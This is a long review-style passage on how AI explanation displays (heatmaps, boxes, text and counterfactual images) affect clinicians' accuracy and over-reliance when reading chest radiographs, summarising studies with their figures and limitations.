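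*Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) is a study of lung nodules and masses at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. Ten radiologists read 140 radiographs, 81 of which showed a nodule confirmed by a tissue sample. They read them without AI and with three versions of a commercial product's display, leaving four weeks between readings.

| Display | Radiologists' AUROC | P value against no AI |
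|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the plain text improved on reading without AI. The last two rows differ only in the overlay, and the AUROC was 0.03 higher with it. However, the researchers compared each display only with no AI, so they didn't test whether that difference was more than chance. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the overlay helped, but it doesn't show that it did harm either.

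The fuller displays may have done badly because radiologists had too little time to use them. Tang and colleagues allowed 25 seconds per case and list this among the study's limitations. Time can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' trial took less than half as long and still did better with a heatmap. The overlay in Melbourne also appeared only when the AI reported a finding, so radiologists there never saw one on a radiograph that the AI had cleared. Most of the benefit in the larger trial came from such radiographs.

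### The studies side by side

The table compares reading radiographs with the AI's answer alone to reading them with the same answer and a visual mark. For the study by Gaube and colleagues, the table combines advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a radiologist.

| Study | Year | Readers | Disease | Mark added | Result of adding it |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 2024 | 113 radiologists | Lung lesions | Grad-CAM heatmap | Balanced accuracy up 4.7 points, sensitivity unchanged |
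| Gaube and colleagues | 2023 | 117 physicians outside radiology | Various chest findings | Arrows placed by a radiologist | Accuracy up 5.7 points |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2023 | 106 radiologists | Various chest findings | Arrows placed by a radiologist | Accuracy up 3.4 points, not significant |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2023 | 5 radiologists | Lung cancer | Boxes chosen by the researchers | More cancers found when the AI was right, fewer missed when it was wrong |
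| Wollek and colleagues | 2023 | 3 radiologists, including 2 residents | Pneumothorax | Grad-CAM and attention-based maps | Sensitivity up 1 point, specificity unchanged |
| Tang and colleagues | 2023 | 10 radiologists, including 2 trainees | Lung nodules and masses | Commercial overlay | AUROC up 0.03, not tested |

Surprisingly, radiologists gained at least as much from Grad-CAM heatmaps in Senoner and colleagues' 2024 trial as from perfectly placed arrows in Gaube and colleagues' study. The gap may mean nothing, since the measures differ and both estimates are imprecise, but the content of the AI's answer could also explain it. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists received only a number, which didn't indicate where a lesion might be, whereas Gaube and colleagues' readers received written findings and a diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this was enough for a radiologist to know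 where to look. A heatmap probably adds less when the AI's written answer already includes the finding and its location.

Some larger studies compare one kind of explanation with another, so they can't show whether either is better than no explanation. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, for example, describes an experiment in which 220 physicians worked with two kinds, highlighted regions and similar past cases.

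It is uncertain how far these results apply to pneumonia. By looking at the highlighted area, a radiologist can often decide whether a nodule is there, but not whether an opacity is pneumonia. A heatmap might still reduce false alarms if it makes her more willing to accept that a clear radiograph is clear, but she would then also accept some of the AI's misses.

The 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues included pneumonia, but its readers were hospital clinicians, not radiologists. Senoner and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 points in that trial. They suggest that the gain was smaller than in their own study because the clinicians also saw deliberately biased models, which may have made them trust the AI less.

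## What happens to readers when the AI or its heatmap is wrong?

Clinicians often accept wrong AI advice about a chest radiograph, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. Heatmaps have so far done little to prevent it. The most useful evidence comes from three experiments published in 2023 and 2024, with a total of 762 participants. The experiments differ in their readers, their AI and the kind of explanation they showed. Their results seem to conflict unless cases with right advice are separated from cases with wrong advice.

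### A deliberately biased AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants had a median age of 34, and none took part as a radiologist.

The trial used nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer keep up with the body's needs. Each vignette included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph. Clinicians made three judgements per vignette, on how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, had caused the failure. Accuracy was the share of judgements that were correct.

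Clinicians read the first two vignettes without AI to provide a baseline. The next six included AI ratings, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. In the last vignette, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
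|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, rating only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, rating and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, rating only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, rating and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

These figures pool the three diagnoses, so they don't show how accurate the clinicians were on pneumonia alone.

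The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have reduced accuracy slightly further, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss, but the trial rules out a full recovery. With the standard model, the heatmap group was 1.5 points more accurate, and that difference may also be due to chance, since the two groups' intervals overlap widely.

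According to The Hospitalist, the biased ratings mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians attributed respiratory failure to diseases that had not caused it. Heatmaps did little to correct this.

Whether such an AI improves accuracy on average depends on q, the share of its predictions that are biased. Without heatmaps, the average change in accuracy is 2.9(1 − q) − 11.3q, which is positive only if q is below about 20%. With heatmaps, it is 4.4(1 − q) − 9.1q, which is positive only if q is below about 33%. In the trial q was 50%, so on average both groups did worse with AI than without it. The gap between the two limits is uncertain because the heatmaps' effect on accuracy was not clearly different from zero for either biased or unbiased predictions. Clinicians might also react differently if biased predictions were rare.

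Later papers sometimes cite only part of this result. In a passage about the harm that explanations can do, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but omits that it lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without them. A reader could conclude that the heatmaps caused the loss, when it came from the AI's predictions and was, if anything, slightly smaller with heatmaps.

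### Colour on the bones

The researchers trained one of the biased models to predict age, then presented its output as a pneumonia rating, so it gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heatmaps. The colour lies on the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae because the network used features such as low bone density to recognise old age. On another radiograph, the standard model's heatmap shows colour over one lung. The patient whose bones were highlighted did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

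The researchers had expected clinicians to notice that the model was focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had designed the maps to make this obvious and that the result surprised them.

The map seems to have been faithful, since it coloured the bones, which the network did use. The failure came in getting from the map to the right conclusion. The clinician has to notice that the colour follows bone and not lung, and know that a heatmap shows what the model used, which may not be where the disease is. She then has to work out that bones reveal age, so the rating reflects age and not infection, and she should ignore it. Nothing on the screen identifies the coloured feature as bone density. A frontal radiograph also shows the ribs on top of the lungs, so colour on the bones of the chest may not look badly out of place.

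Many of the participants probably had no reason to look for such a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had ever used a clinical decision support tool. The answer was also believable, because pneumonia is common in people over 80 and a high rating for an old patient who is struggling to breathe would not surprise most doctors.

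Even a clinician who was not misled by the heatmap would have gained only a reason to ignore the AI. She would still have had to diagnose the patient herself, and the clinicians were wrong in 27% of their judgements without AI.

### Right or wrong advice, good or poor explanation

The bone maps were an extreme case because a wrong prediction came with a plainly irrelevant map. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied the full range of combinations of right and wrong predictions and maps, using a real model's mistakes. Their 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology residents, mostly in the United Kingdom and Romania. All had some training in reading chest radiographs, but none was a specialist radiologist.

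Each participant read 80 radiographs, each with a short clinical context. For each radiograph, the AI named one finding, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The findings were pneumonia, atelectasis, pulmonary oedema, heart failure or fluid overload, aspiration (inhaled material) and bleeding into the alveoli. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in 70% of them.

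Participants read 20 radiographs in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The order of the conditions was random. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier produced all the advice. A language component trained on radiologists' reports generated the explanations.

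Three experienced radiologists had judged beforehand whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the heatmap or text picked out findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis, so the explanation could still score well. This rating does not measure faithfulness, because the radiologists could not see what the model had computed.

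Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

| | AI advice wrong | AI advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Good explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

In the earlier example, the AI mistakes an 82-year-old woman's heart failure for pneumonia, and the heatmap colours the fluid at the base of her right lung. This heatmap is misleading because it marks a real opacity that would be relevant if she had pneumonia. If it had coloured her shoulder instead, it would have been revealing. If the AI correctly diagnosed pneumonia but the heatmap coloured the shoulder, the heatmap would be confusing.

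Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions across all cases, but differences appeared when the researchers separated cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. When they did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and heatmaps with text lowered it by 3.9 points, although the second result was not quite significant (p = 0.06). When they matched, readers with both a heatmap and text were more accurate than readers with no explanation (by 6.3 points), text alone (7.1 points) or a heatmap alone (4.5 points).

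Text explanations alone made readers more likely to accept the AI's advice: they did so in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, readers with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than readers with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both. The effect was worst when a well-rated text supported a wrong diagnosis, which raised agreement with the AI by 10.1 points compared with no explanation.

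The same willingness to agree helped readers when the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, readers with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than readers with a heatmap. Badly placed heatmaps seem to have led readers to reject correct diagnoses more often than flawed text did.

Some of these differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The benefit of combining a heatmap with text, when quality and correctness matched, remained significant and is the most reliable result. The 4.9-point drop with heatmaps alone needs confirmation.

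### How often the map has to match

The results allow a rough estimate of when a heatmap is worth showing. By subtraction, readers with a heatmap alone gained 6.3 − 4.5 = 1.8 points over no explanation when quality and correctness matched. They lost 4.9 points when the two did not match. If p is the share of cases in which they match, the average effect of the heatmap is

1.8p − 4.9(1 − p) = 6.7p − 4.9

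This is positive only if p is above about 73%. For a heatmap with text, the same calculation gives 6.3p − 3.9(1 − p), which is positive if p is above about 38%.

These thresholds are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the gain from the combined explanation as 4.3 points, not 6.3. With the lower figure, the threshold for the combination would be 48%, and heatmaps alone would bring no gain even in matching cases. With either figure, a heatmap alone needs to match the advice in a large majority of cases to be useful to readers like these.

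If a map's quality is unrelated to whether the advice is right, and half of all maps are good, then p is 50% however accurate the AI is, because half of the right answers get good maps and half of the wrong answers get poor ones. With the first set of figures, readers would lose about 1.6 points from the heatmap alone.

Evidence on the value of p is mixed. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for false positives were about as concentrated on the chest as maps for correct findings, which suggests that a map's quality is almost unrelated to whether the finding is correct. But the radiologists in *Fool Me Once?* rated explanations of wrong advice much lower. This may be partly because they judged whether the colour was relevant to the diagnosis, not just how much of it fell on the chest.

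The radiologists had also judged whether the finding was present before they rated the map. Someone who has just decided that a patient doesn't have pneumonia will find it easy to criticise a pneumonia map. A doctor on a ward has to use the map while she is still deciding, so the ratings probably exaggerate how easily she would spot a problem from it.

### Boxes that speed up agreement

Better localization does not make a doctor safer if the advice is wrong. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues with 220 American physicians, most of them residents. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

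Each physician diagnosed eight cases. For each case, they read a clinical history and looked at the radiograph, then received advice from a simulated AI called ChestAId, which the researchers described as comparable to experts. They could accept, modify or reject the advice, which was right in six randomly chosen cases and wrong in the other two.

In the study, some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the radiograph that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical radiograph of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists prepared both by hand, so the boxes were not heatmaps.

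| | Box on the radiograph | Typical radiograph for comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, which matters more than the 2.5-point difference between them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice.

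The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which combines whether a physician agreed with the AI and how quickly. It was higher with boxes for both radiologists and other physicians, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box gives the doctor somewhere to look immediately, and she may take an abnormality inside it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

In four of the eight cases, the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia. One of these radiographs was normal, one showed pulmonary oedema and two showed a pneumothorax. Physicians diagnosed these cases correctly in 21 of 97 readings with boxes (22%) and 32 of 128 with comparison images (25%).

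The AI's advice strongly affected physicians' diagnoses of the patient with pulmonary oedema. When the AI correctly suggested oedema, 149 of 159 physicians got the diagnosis right. When it suggested pneumonia in the left lower lobe, only 10 of 54 did. They all saw the same radiograph and were randomly assigned their advice, so the difficulty of the image can't explain the difference.

Without a group that received advice but no explanation, the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance the boxes caused. Hints from other studies conflict. In Senoner and colleagues' trial, radiologists overruled somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw heatmaps, but that difference may have been due to chance. In Bernstein and colleagues' lung cancer study, boxes on false alarms did not increase radiologists' errors, which were already very common.

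### How the three results fit together

All three results fit the idea that a heatmap helps only if it looks good when the AI's advice is right and poor when the advice is wrong.

Physicians in the ChestAId experiment could not use the boxes to tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers made the boxes more precise when the AI's stated confidence was high, but they chose that confidence at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. The boxes could still make it faster and easier to agree with the AI.

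The bone maps fit this account less well. They were poor maps attached to misleading predictions, so by Kayser and colleagues' reasoning they should have helped readers notice that the predictions were wrong. They recovered only 2.3 points, which may have been chance. But the two experiments agree better than their conclusions suggest. Heatmaps alone gained about 1.8 points in the matching cases of *Fool Me Once?*, well within the interval that Jabbour and colleagues report. The benefit from a map whose quality matches that of the advice may be small.

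Readers also need to understand a heatmap to catch the AI's mistakes with it. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* had shown in a screening test that they could read chest radiographs, and the AI named one finding for them to check. They also had some practice in judging explanations, because they were asked how useful each one had been. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the worse the radiologists' rating was, so some of them evidently used incoherent maps to catch mistakes. The hospital clinicians in the biased-AI trial, by contrast, had to consider three diseases at once, and most did not know that such a bias was possible.

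An average over all cases can hide these effects. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% after they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, but these averages don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

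### Would better-trained readers resist?

The clinicians misled by the bone maps were not radiologists. Most evidence suggests that experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

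| Readers' experience | Rated correctly with right suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists lost about 37 points, compared with about 60 for the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast-imaging residents, reports more hopeful results. Wrong estimates lowered the share of correct management decisions from 84.0% to 67.3% overall, but diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among residents early in their training and stayed stable among advanced ones.

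Neither study showed readers heatmaps, so they measured how well readers resisted the AI's answer, not how well they interpreted a heatmap. A radiologist may be better at recognising pneumonia without being better at judging what a coloured collarbone implies about a neural network. Teaching clinicians about heatmaps and shortcuts might help, but none of these experiments compared readers who had that training with readers who hadn't.

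### Time pressure and artificial conditions

Readers can over-rely on AI even when they are not rushed. The physicians using ChestAId could return to the radiograph whenever they liked, yet they spent only about 20 seconds on the advice, and no longer on wrong advice than on right. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no more time on poor explanations than on good ones. If bad heatmaps had regularly made them stop and think, they should have taken longer on those cases.

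In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and co-authors argue that the time pressure clinicians usually work under would probably make errors from automation bias worse. But a doctor responsible for a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer completing a web survey, and can ask a colleague or order a CT scan.

The bias in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues was also unrealistic, since no hospital would knowingly install an age detector as a pneumonia model. This could distort the result in either direction. The bias was cruder than most real shortcuts, which should have made it easier to spot. A real model might rely partly on age and partly on the lungs, and its heatmap would highlight both. But half of the AI predictions in the trial came from biased models, and clinicians had only six AI vignettes in which to notice a problem, whereas doctors who use one product for months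 might learn to recognise its recurring errors.

The use of simulated AI is a weaker objection, which applies to ChestAId and the mammography experiment. *Fool Me Once?* used a working classifier with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and still found that mismatched explanations did harm. However, the researchers selected its cases to include enough errors and a wide range of explanation quality, so the direction of the effects may carry over to a hospital better than their size.

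Another weakness of the biased-AI trial is that its baseline used different patients. Clinicians always read the two vignettes without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with later vignettes. These effects are unlikely to have biased the comparison between groups with and without heatmaps, because the trial assigned clinicians to those groups at random and both groups followed the same order.

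### Newer studies

Work published in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed the general danger more clearly than the specific role of heatmaps.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants, who were radiographers (the staff who take X-ray images) and radiography students, judged each image unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally judged the examination with the AI's written answer and its confidence.

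On examinations that showed an injury or other abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after readers saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the written answer. Both changes were statistically significant. The heatmap alone may have drawn attention to the wrong place, or left readers unsure whether colour meant disease. When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points of accuracy over the whole sequence and qualified radiographers lost 4.3.

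The study is limited as evidence about pneumonia. A fracture is easier to check than most opacities, and many participants looked at the images on their phones. Participants also saw the heatmap before the AI's answer, whereas most commercial products show the two together.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students chest radiographs with AI diagnoses, one right and one wrong for each of eight kinds of explanation and for no explanation. Participants trusted half of the false AI diagnoses. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps, but even with a box combined with a written report, the format they rated highest, 32% of their diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. Each format had only one wrong AI diagnosis, so one unusually hard radiograph could have changed the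 ranking. The survey is therefore better evidence that people accept false AI diagnoses than that heatmaps are the worst format.

Explanations in other forms can have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with a chatbot's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the chatbot's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Questions with citations may have differed from those without, so the citations may not have caused the whole change. Still, the pattern resembles that in *Fool Me Once?*, where written explanations supporting a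 wrong answer made readers more likely to accept it.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If readers can't reliably reject wrong predictions, software could withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to an AI that always gave a prediction and 134 to one that sometimes withheld it.

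When the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 55% of the time if they saw its prediction and 62% of the time if the software withheld it. The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction suggests that withholding wrong predictions prevents some of the harm they cause.

However, withholding predictions made clinicians more likely to leave a patient's condition untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI before. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Software that shows a heatmap only for reported findings could falsely reassure readers in the same way.

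The experiment also assumes that the software can identify which predictions to withhold. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, a model's confidence separated correct findings from wrong ones only moderately well. A hospital using the same approach would therefore hide some correct predictions and still show some wrong ones.

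## What do clinicians think of heatmaps, and does their opinion match their performance?

Clinicians mostly call heatmaps useful, but their opinions are a poor guide to how much heatmaps help them. In one experiment that measured both opinion and performance, readers preferred written explanations, although these made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

### What doctors say about the maps

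In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) asked 26 medical experts, eight of them radiologists, to rate Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of two networks' classifications. One network classified chest radiographs of young children as pneumonia or normal, and the other classified CT scans as COVID-19 or not.

Twenty of the 26 participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at least 3 out of 5. Although 3 is the middle of the scale, the researchers count these ratings as positive. Twenty-two gave Grad-CAM at least 3 for how easy its maps were to understand, but only nine gave it 4 or 5. Still, 19 participants preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. Some worried that LIME's greyed-out areas could hide important details.

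Participants were more divided on trust. Eleven said that seeing the maps had increased their trust in AI, 12 were unsure and three said it had made no difference. Thirteen thought the colours made the scans harder to read, and some pointed out that colour-blind doctors would struggle with them. Others feared that the maps would bias them or distract them from the original image.

These opinions are mostly first impressions. Sixteen of the participants had never used an AI imaging tool, and only four had heard of explainable AI in medical imaging. The participants didn't diagnose anything with the maps, so the survey can't show whether the maps would have helped them. They also couldn't check whether the maps were faithful to what the networks had computed, so a participant who called a map accurate could judge only its plausibility.

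Shin and colleagues surveyed South Korean doctors who had used an AI product at work for over a year. Most clinicians outside radiology (59%) preferred the colour heatmap, while nine of the 13 radiologists (69%) preferred greyscale. This difference is tentative because there were so few radiologists. Colour may also matter less than how many types of finding the software recognises, since more than 80% of both groups preferred version 3, which had a greyscale map but recognised nine types instead of three.

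When the doctors chose the software's main advantages, 66% included finding lesions, but only 13%, none of them radiologists, included telling diseases apart.

Doctors in both groups believed that the AI had made them faster and more accurate. When asked how much they changed their readings after consulting it, on a scale from 0 to 100%, clinicians answered 21% on average and radiologists 16%. Shin and colleagues did not check whether those changes were correct, so the survey doesn't show whether they fixed mistakes or introduced new ones.

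### Heatmaps in a primary care clinic

Interviews show more clearly when a heatmap becomes hard to use. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. The clinic used Lunit INSIGHT CXR to sort radiographs into normal and abnormal before a radiologist reported them. The doctors saw a heatmap beside a table of findings.

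Several doctors found the map helpful when it marked a single abnormality, but one said that when it marked many, "the whole heat map lights up then I'm scratching my head". Another doctor noted that the software didn't compare a radiograph with earlier ones. It would still mark a pneumonia that was clearing up as abnormal, but the doctor wanted to know whether it had improved.

Doctors also complained that the software reported too much. The clinic had lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to avoid missing disease, and over about ten weeks the software flagged 410 of 587 radiographs (70%) as abnormal. Many doctors therefore waited for the radiologist's report when the software found something, and valued it more for quickly clearing normal radiographs.

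Clinicians' trust grew when the AI agreed with their own reading or with the radiologist's report. The radiologist's report is a useful check, but agreement with the clinician's own reading is weaker evidence because the clinician and the AI may have made the same mistake. It also does little to help clinicians decide whom to believe when they and the AI disagree, which is when they most need to know.

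### The explanations readers liked best

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues allows a direct comparison of opinion and performance. After reading radiographs in all four conditions, participants ranked what they believed were four different AI models.

| Explanation shown | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
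| None | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Heatmaps alone had the worst average rank, although more participants ranked the model without explanations last. Participants also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the model with text, but the two were equally accurate.

Readers ranked text highest on average, but it led to the most over-reliance, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The ranking therefore seems to reflect how convincing each format was more than how much it helped. A low opinion of heatmaps may have made readers less likely to accept the model's mistakes, but it would also make them more likely to reject its correct answers.

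Participants were somewhat better at judging individual explanations, rating an explanation as more useful when their own answer was correct. But they also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI. When they had accepted a wrong diagnosis, they were more likely to call an explanation useful if it contained more correct information, so some of the explanations they rated as useful may have misled them.

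### What eye tracking shows

Doctors can also be wrong about how they use the AI, so researchers have recorded where they look. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which showed a single lung nodule or mass.

The researchers simulated an AI that drew boxes rather than heatmaps. They put correct boxes on 96 of the nodules and false ones on structures that readers often mistake for disease, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows. They told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

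All three radiologists read the images with boxes first, then without them at least two weeks later. An appendix swaps the labels of the two sessions, but the methods description and the main results both match this order.

On radiographs with a correctly boxed nodule, the radiologists' gaze reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so the boxes apparently did not stop them from searching elsewhere. The longer reading time differs from the Korean doctors' belief that AI saved them time, though the displays and the work were different.

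The order of the sessions makes these changes hard to interpret. The radiologists may have been slower in the first session because the task was new. Two of them also spent 7 to 9 seconds longer in that session on healthy radiographs where no box appeared, so checking boxes can't explain all the extra time. The other radiologist spent about 4 seconds on such images in the session with boxes and 17 in the session without, and seems to have treated the absence of a box as a sign that the image was clear.

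The accuracy results show the risk of that habit. The table gives the number of correct answers without boxes and then with them, calculated from the published percentages.

| Radiograph and box | Images | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nodule, correct box | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodule, no box | 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Nodule, box in the wrong place | 12 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
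| No nodule, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No nodule, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

Correct boxes helped all three radiologists, raising their combined accuracy from 72% to 89%. On healthy radiographs, false boxes lowered combined accuracy from 86% to 64%, mostly because of Radiologist 2. For the 24 nodules that had no correct box, Radiologist 2 gave 16 correct answers without the display and two with it.

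Even so, Radiologist 2 got 146 of the 180 images right with boxes and 133 without. The other two also did better overall with boxes. Any of them could truthfully have said the boxes helped, without noticing the mistakes the boxes had caused. Three readers, and only 12 images in some groups, are too few to show how common Radiologist 2's behaviour is.

### Showing what would change the AI's answer

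Counterfactual images address a common complaint about heatmaps, that they show where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was. A counterfactual is a copy of the radiograph, altered so that the AI's answer changes. If the original answer was pneumonia, the white patch might fade until the answer becomes normal.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, made such images for a pneumonia classifier by training one network to make normal radiographs look like pneumonia and another to do the reverse. They penalised both networks whenever an altered image did not change the classifier's prediction. With this penalty, 95% of the altered test images changed the prediction, compared with 38% without it.

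They then tested the images on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had health care experience. Each participant saw counterfactuals, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's score back through the network to the pixels. The main task was to predict whether the AI would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 radiographs, half of which it misclassified.

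Participants who saw counterfactuals predicted the AI's answers much better than the LIME and LRP groups and were more satisfied with the explanations. They trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but the difference from the LIME group was not significant (p = 0.07). The LIME group's trust may not have been justified, since its members were worse at predicting and describing what the AI did.

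The maps may have confused people because the classifier used similar areas of the lungs whether it classified the lungs as cloudy or clear. Some participants who had seen maps thought the AI was focusing on the abdomen, spine or armpits.

However, the prediction task favoured counterfactuals because they almost give away the AI's answer. If the altered image has clearer lungs than the original, the AI must have called the original pneumonia. The results also don't show whether counterfactuals help anyone diagnose pneumonia, since someone can predict an AI's wrong answer without realising that it is wrong.

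Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested counterfactuals on two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a radiograph into a shorter list of numbers, z, and then rebuilds the image from it. They change the list in the direction that most affects the classifier's output:

z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

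Here D rebuilds an image from the list, f is the classifier's output for one finding, and λ sets the size and direction of the change. Negative values of λ remove the features that led to the finding, and the software plays the rebuilt images as a short video. Editing the pixels directly could change the classifier's output through differences too small to see, whereas the autoencoder keeps the result looking like a radiograph.

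The video can also leave out evidence. For images labelled as showing disease, rebuilding the radiograph lowered the classifier's output by an average of 0.12 before the researchers made any changes, so the rebuilt image had probably lost some of the detail the classifier used.

The radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw each prediction twice, once with three kinds of gradient-based map and once with the video and a map made from it. The predicted findings included lung opacity but not pneumonia as a diagnosis.

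With the video, confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false ones, though the second increase was not significant (p = 0.57). A good warning should have lowered confidence in false predictions, and Cohen and colleagues say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, though some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

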